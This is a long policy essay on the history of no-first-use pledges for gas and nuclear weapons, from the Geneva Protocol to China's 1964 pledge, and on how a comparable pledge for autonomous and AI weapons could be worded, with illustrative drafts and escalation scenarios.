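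The parties also disagreed about what they had banned. When the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, it argued that the protocol did not cover them. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution that treated the use of any chemical agent in war as illegal. Britain had said in 1930 that the protocol covered tear gas, but in 1970 it exempted CS, the kind the Americans were using, arguing that CS was not harmful to humans.

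States eventually replaced the conditional promises of the 1925 Geneva Protocol with unconditional ones. Each party to the 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons commits itself separately, "never under any circumstances", and gives up the weapons as well as their use. Most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the protocol. The conditional promise about gas became a complete ban, but this took almost seventy years, and governments did not much value the weapon they were giving up.

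### China and the Soviet Union

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that it would "never at any time and under any circumstances" use nuclear weapons first. No other nuclear pledge is as broad. It names no adversary, contains no exceptions and requires nothing in return. China gave up very little by making it, since the United States had more than 30,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 5,000, and a Chinese first strike on either would have been suicidal.

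On 15 June 1982, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read out a message from Leonid Brezhnev at the United Nations, as The Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley* (1982) reported. The message committed the Soviet Union, effective immediately, not to use nuclear weapons first. In *Message from L.I. Brezhnev*, Brezhnev (1982) reasoned that if the other nuclear powers did the same, nobody could use the weapons at all. He left room to abandon the pledge by adding that Moscow would "continue to take into account how the other nuclear Powers act".

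NATO governments did not believe him. They also had a practical reason not to make the same pledge, which US Secretary of State Alexander Haig explained to Gromyko that month. The West had never tried to match the conventional forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. By Haig's count, the Soviet side had twice as many divisions deployed forward, three times as many tanks and four times as much artillery. He said the superpowers should be judged "not by our dedication to slogans, but by our actions", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

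After the Cold War, evidence from archives gave the sceptics considerable support. Germany took over the East German army's records in 1990, and its defence ministry published a study of them, translated in the Wilson Center's *Warsaw Pact Military Planning in Central Europe*. Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, found that the Warsaw Pact had long rehearsed an offensive to reach the English Channel within days. A collection of Warsaw Pact papers from the National Security Archive (2005) includes plans to use nuclear weapons first, "ostensibly to preempt Western first-use". According to the Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives*, this approach changed only in 1986, four years after the pledge. That year Poland's leader, General Jaruzelski, told Mikhail Gorbachev that nobody should expect to "sip a cup of coffee in Paris after five or six days"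 of nuclear war.

These papers do not quite prove that Brezhnev was lying, because staff officers plan for many things that their leaders would never order, and the Pact had been planning deep attacks since the 1960s. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews which suggest that the Soviet leadership was terrified of nuclear war while it prepared to fight one. During one exercise, Brezhnev reportedly trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted his defence minister's assurance that it was only an exercise. According to The Black Vault, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev insisted in the same interviews that the Soviet Union had never intended to strike first. He had a motive to say so even if it was false, but the interviews also contain some evidence that the pledge affected war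 planning.

The pledge and the plans could coexist because of pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who seems about to strike. A general who is sure that NATO is preparing to fire may regard his own launch as early retaliation, even though it would be a first strike.

Russia dropped the pledge in November 1993. By then its conventional forces were deteriorating badly, and the United States had never reciprocated. But in September 1994, Russia and China promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. Moscow gave up little by making this promise, because the two governments were on increasingly good terms and Russia's new fears were mostly about the West.

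### India's exceptions

India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and adopted a no-first-use policy soon afterwards. But the doctrine it published in 2003 allows it to use nuclear weapons first in response to a major biological or chemical attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere.

India's commitment to the rest is uncertain. Prime Minister Narendra Modi has said that India will keep the policy "whichever government comes to power", but Indian officials openly discussed dropping it in 2016 and 2019. *Is India's Nuclear Doctrine Credible?* (Singh, 2017) describes a debate among former officials and analysts that exposed doubts about the doctrine's credibility. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* (Tannenwald, 2021) finds that the inhibition against first use is weak in Pakistan and at risk in India.

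Pakistan has refused to make a no-first-use pledge, for much the same reason as NATO. Tannenwald (2019), in *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy*, argues that states usually decide based on the balance of conventional forces. A state that expects to win without nuclear weapons wants to keep a war non-nuclear, while one that expects to lose wants to be able to threaten nuclear use. India has a much larger army than Pakistan, so it can more safely make the pledge. The Takshashila Institution (2019), an Indian think tank, adds that China and India are both vast countries that need not fear a large-scale invasion. This argument fits China's 1964 pledge better than Tannenwald's does, because China's army was still far from modern at the time.

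### China's treaty proposal

China has also tried to turn its policy into a treaty. It gave a draft to the United States, Russia, Britain and France in 1994, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a new version in July 2024 in the *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative*. Each party would renounce the first use of nuclear weapons against any other party, "at any time and under any circumstances". The treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, so no party could add an exception like India's. China would accept a joint political statement instead.

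China's draft is shorter and weaker than that clause suggests. It covers only the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, omitting India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It protects the parties only from each other. For countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and South Korea, it offers a promise to support a separate treaty. A party may leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The NPT has a similar clause but requires three months' notice. The draft mentions no notice, so as written, a government could withdraw and launch a nuclear attack on the same day. The draft also does not limit how the parties deploy their forces.

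China has kept calling for a no-first-use treaty. In its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked the 2026 NPT review conference to endorse one. On 16 October 2026, 62 years to the day after China's original pledge, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, repeated the call at the United Nations, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026).

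### Why the United States has declined

The United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, though only in extreme circumstances that threaten its vital interests or those of its allies. It has several times considered giving up this option. The Obama administration reportedly rejected the idea twice (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021). In 2016 it came close to adopting a no-first-use pledge but decided against it at the last minute, largely because European and Asian allies objected. As a candidate in 2020, Joe Biden favoured declaring that the "sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, respond to it. His administration's 2022 nuclear review adopted neither a no-first-use pledge nor a sole-purpose declaration.

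Tannenwald makes the fullest case for a pledge. She argues that it would make a crisis with Russia or China less dangerous and let the United States build a smaller, less threatening force. She sees very few military tasks that need a nuclear weapon, and none in which using one first would improve a bad situation. She also argues that "calculated ambiguity", the policy of keeping adversaries guessing, has not obviously deterred much. American nuclear weapons did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 or Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine. The usual counterexample is Saddam Hussein, who did not use chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, supposedly because of an American nuclear threat. Tannenwald follows the political scientist Scott Sagan in thinking it very unlikely that the threat was the reason. She notes that several retired Pentagon leaders, including former defence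 secretary William Perry, agree with her conclusion.

Her list of failures is weaker evidence than it looks, since few people ever thought a nuclear threat would stop hijackers. Wars that did not happen are harder to judge, because nobody can say for certain why they did not.

America's allies worry about conventional invasion. For decades the United States has promised to defend them against one, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Narang and Panda (2021), in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use*, observe that adversaries may care more about what America can do than about what it declares, but allies pay close attention to the declarations because "their very existence may depend" on them. William Alberque examines the problem country by country in a Pacific Forum paper (2025) and warns that if Washington ruled out first use, China might be more willing to attack Taiwan, and North Korea to restart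 its war with the South.

Tannenwald replies that the threat was never believable. She quotes Henry Kissinger, "Great powers don't commit suicide for their allies", and recommends defending allies with conventional forces. Sagan thinks earlier studies exaggerated the diplomatic harm a pledge would do and gave too little weight to its value in discouraging the spread of nuclear weapons. But Tannenwald's reply depends on her judgement in 2019 that no likely adversary could defeat the United States and its allies in a long conventional war. Alberque believes China now expects to win a short one over Taiwan. If that is right, the conventional balance is moving towards one in which states usually want to keep a first-use threat.

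An ally that stopped trusting the American guarantee might also build its own bomb. In his speech calling for a treaty, Li complained that people in a non-nuclear state openly advocate nuclear weapons and want to revise the "three non-nuclear principles", which are Japan's. The no-first-use pledge that China wants from the United States could strengthen their position.

Some critics also want to keep the threat of nuclear retaliation for chemical and biological attacks, as India does. In 2018 the Trump administration extended the American threat to some cyberattacks. Others object that a state which gives up striking enemy missiles must aim at cities instead. Tannenwald concedes this is a legitimate point, but answers that strikes on missile bases would also kill enormous numbers of civilians.

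Tannenwald concedes that North Korea's leaders could feel pressure to fire early even if the United States pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, because American conventional forces alone might be able to destroy much of their arsenal. She still thinks a pledge would remove one source of danger, and that it would do more good in conflicts between more evenly matched sides.

She would accept an intermediate step that Sagan and the analyst Jeffrey Lewis proposed. The United States would promise not to use nuclear weapons on any target it could reliably destroy by conventional means. Allies might find that easier to accept because it would not rule out anything their defence requires, but an adversary would have to trust American generals to decide what counts as "reliably".

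### The charge that China uses its pledge as cover

Alberque mainly accuses China of bringing up no-first-use whenever it needs to divert attention from its own weapons. In 1964 it wanted to soften the outrage over its first test. In 1994 it circulated a draft treaty while refusing to join the other powers' halt to testing, and it tested again the day after the 1995 NPT review conference ended. By 2024 it was rapidly building nuclear forces and refusing to negotiate limits on them. American officials had similar doubts. In May 2024 Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins asked how a pledge fitted with China's build-up, and "how sincere are they?" (quoted in Salisbury CND's *The NPT*, 2024).

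The timing in 1964 proves nothing, because China could hardly have promised not to use nuclear weapons first before it had any. The timing in 1994 and 2024 is more suspicious, and China's replies have not eased doubts. According to Xinhua, Li told the United Nations that the policy "has not changed and will not change", and that asking China to join three-way disarmament talks was unfair, unreasonable and unworkable while its arsenal was so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

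Even if the accusation is true, the offer may still be worth taking, because governments often make useful agreements for cynical reasons. The other side has more reason to ask whether it would learn anything new from a Chinese promise about what China would do in a war. The same test applies to an American promise.

### Cheap and costly signals

*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) found that rivals believed the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges only if relations were already fairly good, or if the pledging state's forces could not carry out a first strike against them. An abstract of the same research from the University of Oslo notes that these conditions do not depend on whether anyone has made a pledge, which suggests that rivals believe a pledge mainly when they already have little need for its reassurance.

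The underlying theory is about costly signals. Observers learn very little from a signal that a state with bad intentions could send almost as easily as a state with good ones. A costly signal requires the sender to give up something that an aggressor would want to keep. Honest states usually lose something by sending it too, so many of them will not.

Suppose a government fears that a rival is about to attack. If it strikes first, it loses S, including the damage from retaliation. If it waits, it loses L if the rival attacks and nothing otherwise. When the probability of attack is p, its expected loss from waiting is p × L, so it does better to strike first if p is greater than S/L. With invented values of S = 60 and L = 100, it strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If new weapons make a surprise attack deadlier and L rises to 150, the threshold falls to 40%, although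 neither side has become more hostile.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is aggressive and will attack. The rival makes a no-first-use pledge, which 80% of aggressive states and 90% of peaceful ones would make. Among 100 states of each kind, 170 would make the pledge and 80 of those would be aggressive, so the government's estimate falls only from 50% to 47%. Suppose instead that the rival changes its posture in a way that would hamper a first strike, and that only 10% of aggressive states and 60% of peaceful ones would accept this change. Of the 70 states that would accept it, 10 would be aggressive, so the estimate falls to 14%.

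| What the rival does | Aggressive states that would do it | Peaceful states that would do it | Chance that the rival is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Makes a pledge | 80% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Refuses to make a pledge | 20% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Adopts the restrained posture | 10% | 60% | 0.14 |
| Makes a pledge but rejects the restrained posture | 72% | 36% | 0.67 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the government would have waited even without the pledge. At 0.4, it strikes despite the pledge but waits if the rival changes its posture. The last row assumes that a state's decision to pledge and its choice of posture are independent. In that case, a pledge barely offsets the impression that threatening forces make.

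Rivals learn more when a state refuses an easy pledge than when it makes one, because few states have a good reason to refuse. The United States has such a reason in its promises to allies, so a rival who understands this should not infer much from its refusal to pledge no first use.

The result depends heavily on the percentages, and nobody knows the real ones. The example also leaves out a pledge's effect within the government that makes it. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the US military chiefs to plan their forces on the assumption that "we will not strike first with such weapons". Tannenwald reads this partly as an attempt to fend off the Air Force's demands for a first-strike force and the huge number of weapons that would require. A public pledge could help a finance ministry or a cautious general win the same argument. It would then persuade rivals indirectly, once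 they could see what the country had not built.

### Warheads in storage

The clearest example of a posture that carries a military disadvantage is storing warheads apart from missiles, as China has done for most of its nuclear history. Before a launch, crews must move a warhead from storage to a missile and fit it, which takes time and may be visible to a rival's satellites. This makes a surprise attack harder, so the rival has less to lose by waiting. In the terms of the example, it lowers L as well as p. The disadvantage is that an enemy who strikes without warning may destroy the missiles before anyone can arm them. A government planning to strike first would not want this arrangement, and one that merely fears attack has to think hard before accepting it.

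In 2019, Tannenwald considered China the best example of a no-first-use pledge put into practice. China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, had no tactical nuclear weapons and did not keep its forces ready to launch on warning (as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles). India also stored its warheads and missiles separately.

China has since changed much of this. It has built hundreds of missile silos and, Alberque writes, is developing the ability to launch on warning. Missile submarines have to carry their warheads, because a crew cannot fit them at sea. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit before descending on its target. Alberque concludes that China's forces no longer match its pledge.

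That goes too far, because most of these changes also have a defensive explanation. Submarines are hard to find, and Alberque grants that they are useful for retaliation. A country worried about America's missile defences and precise missiles might reasonably want more warheads. Launching on warning is not first use if the warning is correct, but a country that launches on a false warning will have started a nuclear war even though it meant to keep its promise.

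The build-up therefore removes most of the evidence that made China's pledge believable, though it does not prove that China has abandoned the pledge. In 2019, China had the motive and the promise, and its force was also poorly suited to striking first, so a rival had to rely much less on the promise than it does now.

Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, describes how American and Chinese experts interpret each other's nuclear policies. Many American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear use if it is losing a conventional war, despite its no-first-use pledge, and they see no clear explanation for its nuclear expansion. Chinese analysts see American interest in "damage limitation", or reducing the harm from an enemy's retaliation, as preparation for fighting and winning a nuclear war. Each government regards its own forces as a response to the other's.

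Beijing has responded by repeating its pledge. Asked about China's growing arsenal in June 2026, a defence ministry spokesperson said that the country keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). In October, Li went further, arguing that openness about intentions and policies matters most in current conditions and that the pledge is the most meaningful form of such openness. The research by Talmadge and colleagues suggests nearly the opposite, because rivals who distrust China's intentions will look at its missiles instead.

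China used to justify its secrecy by arguing that a small arsenal is safer if nobody knows its size or location. That is a reasonable argument for hiding mobile missiles, but it is weaker as a reason for refusing to state a total, especially now that the arsenal is larger. Alberque wants China to declare how many warheads it has or plans to build, and to stop producing material for more. A promise to keep the warheads for its silo missiles in storage would address the fear of a first strike more directly. China would probably demand a comparable step from the United States, which keeps its own silo missiles armed and ready to launch. Both countries would need a way to check that the warheads stayed in storage.

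## Writing a no-first-use pledge for AI weapons

China could state its 1964 pledge in one sentence because "nuclear weapons", "use" and "first" needed no explanation. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and no state has set one off in war since 1945, so everyone would recognise a first use. Nuclear weapons also play no part in ordinary fighting, so a state that promises not to use them first can go on fighting as it did before.

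None of this is true of AI. It runs inside weapons that look the same without it, and armies already rely on it every day. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring US drone operations together, as Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Drafters of a no-first-use pledge for such weapons must decide which systems it covers, what counts as use and as first use, what response it allows, and whether it still applies once a war has begun.

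### Which systems the pledge covers

A nuclear weapon is defined by its physics, but a definition of an autonomous weapon has to describe what its software does. Government experts in Geneva had still not agreed on such a definition by 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023).

A broad definition would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets from sensor data rather than human input. Human Rights Watch uses this definition for the scope of its proposed treaty, where it works well enough because the treaty would ban only some of the weapons it covers. But under a no-first-use pledge with this definition, a warship whose automatic gun shot down a missile aimed by a human crew would count as the first to use an autonomous weapon, even though it was only defending itself.

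A no-first-use pledge needs to define its terms from the start, because a leader can announce one in an afternoon and rivals will then judge it by whatever they think the words mean. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, tells diplomats that they can start negotiating before they agree on a definition, as they did in the talks on cluster munitions. That is sound advice for a treaty, because negotiators have years to settle the wording.

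A government could use its own military's definition of AI weapons in a pledge, but it could later rewrite that definition without asking anyone. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by China's state news agency that cites The Washington Post. If a pledge used the directive's definition, any change to that definition would also change what the pledge covered.

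Drafters will probably find it easier to define the attack than the weapon. They can base the definition on who or what chose the target, and on whether the target was a person, a ship or an incoming missile. This still leaves room for dispute, but it does not depend on a list of weapons that will be out of date in a year.

### China's proposed ban on use

On 13 April 2018 China's delegation told the experts in Geneva that it wanted a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". When campaigners asked what this meant, the delegation replied that China supported a ban on use but not on development or production, according to Stop Killer Robots (2018). At the same meeting the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel rejected negotiating any new law, so China seemed the most willing of the major military powers to do so.

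The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest to test fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania (2018) points this out in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. There was strictly no contradiction, since the proposed ban left development alone. The more serious problem was the definition in a paper that China had submitted a few days earlier. It gave lethal autonomous weapons five characteristics:

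1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

Hardly any weapon that an army would want to buy has all five characteristics. Kania observes that a weapon would fall outside the definition if it had a shutdown switch or could distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. A drone could attack infantry all day without supervision and still escape the ban if its operator could recall it. The ban would cover only weapons that nobody can stop and that attack anything, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. In 2011, the Chinese military's own dictionary gave a much broader definition, describing an "artificial intelligence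 weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

Kania suspects that China wanted to stay free to build autonomous weapons while publicly siding with the campaigners, and perhaps to put pressure on democracies, where public opinion matters more. But she also doubts that Chinese commanders, who prize centralised command, would want weapons they could not control. The offer may therefore have been sincere, even though it would have restricted China little.

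China's written position has since become vaguer. In 2016, China supported a binding protocol on use, similar to the one on blinding lasers. Its April 2018 paper left this out, although its delegation called for a ban days later. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated the five characteristics almost word for word, now to define "unacceptable" systems, and proposed a legal instrument to prohibit weapons that had all of them. It did not specify whether the prohibition would cover development as well as use.

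The 2022 paper also described "acceptable" systems, which stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate these. A weapon that nobody can recall, but that can distinguish a tank from a tractor, seems to fall into neither category.

By November 2025 both the definition and the ban had disappeared. In its *Working paper* (2025), China called for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns, and supported further discussion among the experts. It had abstained from the UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, according to the voting records in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It abstained again in October 2026.

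A ban on use resembles a no-first-use pledge in that both allow states to build and stockpile the weapon, but only the pledge lets the victim of an attack respond in kind. That difference might not last, because governments could reserve the right to retaliate, as many did with the 1925 ban on gas. A bigger difference between China's 2018 proposal and its nuclear policy is scope. Its nuclear pledge covers every nuclear weapon it has, while the proposed AI ban covers a weapon that may never exist.

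### What counts as use

The drafter of a no-first-use pledge for AI weapons has to decide at which stage of an attack "use" begins. In an attack by an autonomous drone, engineers train the software, a crew launches the drone and switches on its attack mode, the software picks a target, a person may or may not approve it, and the drone fires.

If recommending targets counts as use, the United States used AI thousands of times in the first weeks of its war with Iran, and no military with similar software could sign the pledge. If only attacks that nobody approved count, whether a country broke the pledge depends on what happened inside a computer or a control room. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, calls this kind of difficulty a "double-distinguishability problem" in his contribution to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which American and Chinese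 members of an unofficial dialogue wrote together. Outsiders struggle to tell military AI software from civilian software, and a drone that uses AI from one that does not. While a nuclear explosion is easy to recognize, the survivors of a sunken boat may never learn whether a pilot or a program chose it as a target.

Human approval can also be a formality. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese contributors, writes that in many systems the person nominally in or on the loop has little real opportunity to intervene. A government could then satisfy its pledge by having a junior officer routinely approve every target. A stricter text could require that the person see the evidence for the target and have time to refuse. The United States and Russia would probably resist this requirement. According to Tan, in September 2026 their diplomats removed from the experts' text in Geneva a provision for human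 review of AI-selected targets before a strike.

It is also harder to define when an autonomous weapon is used. A nuclear missile arrives within about half an hour of its launch, so launch and explosion are practically one event. An autonomous weapon may wait for weeks before it attacks. Suppose one country lays smart mines on Monday, its rival attacks with an autonomous drone on Wednesday, and one of the mines sinks a ship on Friday. The country that laid the mines went first if laying them counts as use, but its rival went first if only the sinking counts.

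Counting the strike as first use is simpler, because other governments can see it. The country that switched the weapon on should then be responsible for whatever the weapon hits, intended or not. But a government could still fill a disputed sea with armed drones in peacetime without breaking its pledge.

### What counts as first

"First" could mean the first time ever, the first time in a war or the first time in a single clash. The distinction matters less for nuclear weapons, because any use would be the first since 1945. It is too late to promise not to be the first ever to use drone swarms. Israel became the first country to send one into combat in May 2021, according to Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons*.

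A pledge not to use AI weapons first in a given war can still be meaningful, but a single breach would release both sides until the war ended, and so would a false accusation that people believed. Russia and Ukraine would each accuse the other of going first. If the pledge covers each clash separately, it applies again once the clash is over, but the parties have to agree on when a clash has ended. That is hard along a front line but manageable between two navies that meet occasionally.

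The pledge should also apply only to attacks by one party on another, as the Geneva Protocol on gas did. Otherwise, an American autonomous strike in the Middle East could release China from its promise about the Taiwan Strait.

Whichever meaning the drafter chooses, the pledge still binds a country that suffers an ordinary attack. If piloted aircraft bombed its bases, it could not respond with autonomous weapons. That option is the main thing a signatory gives up, and losing it would worry a country that expected to be outnumbered, much as NATO worried about being outnumbered by Soviet tanks.

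### What reply is allowed, and whether the pledge lasts into war

Fear of nuclear retaliation helps keep states from breaking a nuclear no-first-use pledge, but retaliation with autonomous weapons is not as threatening. A strike by a drone that chose its own target is not much worse than one by a piloted drone, and the victim can usually do as much damage with ordinary weapons as with autonomous ones.

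If a single breach ended the pledge, as under the gas protocol, the first accident would end it. A safer text would release the victim only if the other side failed to explain the attack and stop the weapons responsible by a fixed deadline, or if such attacks happened repeatedly. The laws that protect civilians would still bind everyone after a release.

China's nuclear pledge applies "under any circumstances", including war. An AI pledge that required human approval in wartime would be hard to keep because of jamming. Kahl makes a less ambitious proposal, in which the United States and China would promise to keep humans in control during peacetime and routine encounters, such as when one side intercepts the other's aircraft or follows its ships. A person would have to authorise any use of weapons, whether or not AI was involved.

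This pledge would restrict both navies very little, because they hardly ever fire at each other in peacetime. It would also apply when one mistaken shot could start a war. It is weakest in situations between peace and war, such as a blockade. The Belfer Center expects American leaders to largely avoid using fully autonomous weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation, and to limit autonomous systems to tasks like gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines. If so, the United States could extend the pledge to blockades without giving up much besides the mines. Drafters could also specify that the pledge ends only when one party gives notice, so that no government can claim after a sinking that the war had already begun.

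### Proposals that come close

Nobody seems to have published an explicit no-first-use pledge for autonomous weapons, drone swarms or AI-run attacks. Kahl's proposal comes closest, but it would require each side to keep a human in charge regardless of who fired first or what else the other side did.

Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that in July 2026 Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Geiss said he would like the United States and China to take it up. A moratorium would restrict what countries build, so it would be more demanding than a no-first-use pledge. It would also require a way to detect that a rival had crossed a threshold in a laboratory.

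Other proposals are unconditional. In 2024, according to Fujimoto and Benz, Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of humans, and agreement on how to rank levels of autonomy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* of 2018, companies and researchers promised to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge made no exception for retaliation, but its signatories did not control armed forces.

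The gap is not very surprising. Campaigners who want a ban have little reason to ask for a promise that would permit these weapons in retaliation, and governments that oppose a ban have mostly tried to avoid any new commitments.

### Three illustrative pledges

The three drafts below are illustrations, and no government has proposed them.

- **People pledge:** "We will not be the first to attack another party with weapons that pick out human beings as targets by themselves."
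- **Approval pledge:** "We will not be the first to carry out an attack on another party that no person has specifically approved."
- **Swarm pledge:** "We will not be the first to send against another party 50 or more armed drones that divide up targets among themselves."

The pledge about people covers what many campaigners consider the worst case. Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained in August that states had not addressed autonomous weapons designed to attack people, even though the experts' text contained useful elements on human control.

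The approval pledge covers attacks on anything, including ships and buildings. Its most important word is "specifically". Without it, a government could argue that the officer who launched a drone in the morning had approved everything it did that day. The pledge would also need to define "attack", because the current wording might cover an AI agent that breaks into a power company's network.

The swarm pledge could use the Brookings article's description of a true swarm, in which the drones communicate and collaborate so that they form a single weapon. The article adds that a swarm is not necessarily autonomous, though no human could control 10,000 drones without help from AI. The threshold of 50 drones is arbitrary, and a general could stay within the pledge by sending 49. Compliance with even a precise threshold may be hard to verify. Outsiders do not know how many drones Israel used in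 2021, so they could not have said whether it had broken such a pledge.

### A patrol boat sunk by mistake

Suppose two countries dispute a strait, and one of them keeps an armed drone there with instructions to defend itself. One morning an officer approves the drone's patrol. Later that day, a patrol boat from the other country turns sharply to avoid fishing nets. The drone's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack, and the drone fires a missile without anyone approving the shot. The boat sinks and six of its crew die.

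| Draft | Has the drone's owner broken it? | May the victim answer in kind? |
|---|---|---|
| People pledge | Probably not, because the software picked out a boat | No, it would be the first to use weapons that hunt people |
| Approval pledge | Yes, even though nobody intended the attack | Yes, by letting its own weapons attack without approval |
| Swarm pledge | No, there was only one drone | No, it would be the first to use a swarm |

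If an AI weapon attacks a vehicle or vessel and kills six people aboard, it probably hasn't broken a pledge against first use on people. A drafter could close this gap by adding "or the vehicles and vessels that carry them". But the pledge would then cover tanks and warships, which are among the targets that armies most want autonomous weapons to attack, so fewer governments would sign.

The approval pledge covers the sinking because it does not mention intent. Adding "deliberately" would spare governments from blame for malfunctions, but any government accused of a breach would then claim a malfunction, and the victim could rarely prove otherwise. Sisson separates technical failures from government decisions, and intentional destruction from accidental or unauthorised destruction. Kahl wants the United States and China to agree on what these categories mean. The categories would be more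 useful for deciding how the victim should respond than whether a breach took place.

Under the approval pledge, the right to answer in kind gives the victim almost nothing. If the victim's leaders decide to retaliate, a person has approved the attack, so the pledge already allows it. Releasing them from the pledge would only let their machines fire without a person deciding that they should.

The word "first" doesn't help this pledge and may harm it. A better wording would be "Until one of us gives notice that this promise has ended, none of our weapons will fire on the other's forces unless a person has approved that attack." This is very close to what Kahl proposed. "First" is still useful in the people and swarm pledges, because a general will not want to face weapons that his own side has sworn never to use.

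### Escalation at machine speed

A government might still want to let its weapons fire without approval after the sinking, arguing that people are too slow to defend a ship. If both sides did this, their systems could start fighting each other.

A drone's targeting radar locks on to a ship. The ship's defences classify the lock as the start of an attack and jam the drone. The drone's software classifies the jamming as an attack and fires a missile. The ship shoots at the drone and at the vessel that launched it, and that vessel returns fire. All this could happen in well under a minute. Each government can honestly produce a record in which the other acted first, because the ship's government counts from the radar lock and the drone's government counts from the jamming. Under a no-first-use pledge, both would conclude that they were free to retaliate.

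Some invented numbers show what matters most. Suppose the two navies meet 100 times a day, and each navy's system mistakes a harmless move for an attack once in 20,000 meetings. That produces one mistaken shot every 100 days on average. If a person must approve any return fire, there may be only that one shot. Suppose instead that the systems fire back automatically after two seconds, that each shot has a 90% chance of provoking another, and that people need 30 seconds to intervene. There is then time for up to 15 shots, and the average number is

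1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 7.9.

If people could intervene in 10 seconds, the average would fall to about four. If they still needed 30 seconds but each shot had only a 50% chance of provoking another, it would fall to two. In this example, making the systems less likely to answer one shot with another helps more than making their supervisors quicker.

There is little evidence that this would happen in a real crisis. Sisson argues that a country using AI-enabled systems to respond to an incident creates further chances for a system to fail or provoke the other side, but she offers no data. She writes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of such a crisis, and Sun adds that there is too little information about how military AI has failed in practice. The Belfer Center also warns that relying too heavily on AI for decisions could lead to unintended clashes and leave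 diplomats little time to stop them.

Financial markets offer a partial precedent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped cause a steep fall in US share prices, which mostly reversed within the hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but no outside authority can halt a battle between two navies, so the navies would have to build the pause into their own weapons. The Belfer Center describes automated warning systems that can suspend an engagement when they detect signs of risk. A captain would hesitate to trust such a system, because he could lose the ship if it paused during a real attack.

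### Giving up a defensive advantage

The most serious objection to any of these pledges is that the defender may need autonomy more than the attacker does. A country with few soldiers could use autonomous weapons to hold off a much larger army. The Belfer Center expects that as defences against drones improve, cheap semi-autonomous weapons will become less effective and the need for fully autonomous ones will become more urgent. In its 2022 paper, China similarly warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence.

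Drafters can meet part of this objection by exempting weapons according to what they shoot at: "This pledge does not apply to weapons that fire only at missiles, shells and uncrewed aircraft on their way to attack." This is safer than distinguishing offensive from defensive autonomous weapons, as China wanted the experts to do. That distinction would not help much, since nearly every government describes its weapons as defensive.

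Under that sentence, a warship could keep its automatic guns, and a city could be defended against a thousand drones without a person approving each shot. The exemption would also reduce the danger of escalation at machine speed. A system that destroys an incoming missile has not hit any of the other side's people or ships, so it is less likely to trigger more fire from the other side's machines. Return fire at the ship that launched the missile would still need a person's approval.

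The exemption would not satisfy an army that is short of infantry. An automatic gun that defends a trench against advancing soldiers shoots at people, so the people pledge would forbid the army to use it first, even in defence. A drafter could add another exception for fixed guns in marked areas, but an army could declare its whole front line a marked area. A country that expects an invasion will probably refuse the people pledge, or sign it only with a neighbour it does not fear.

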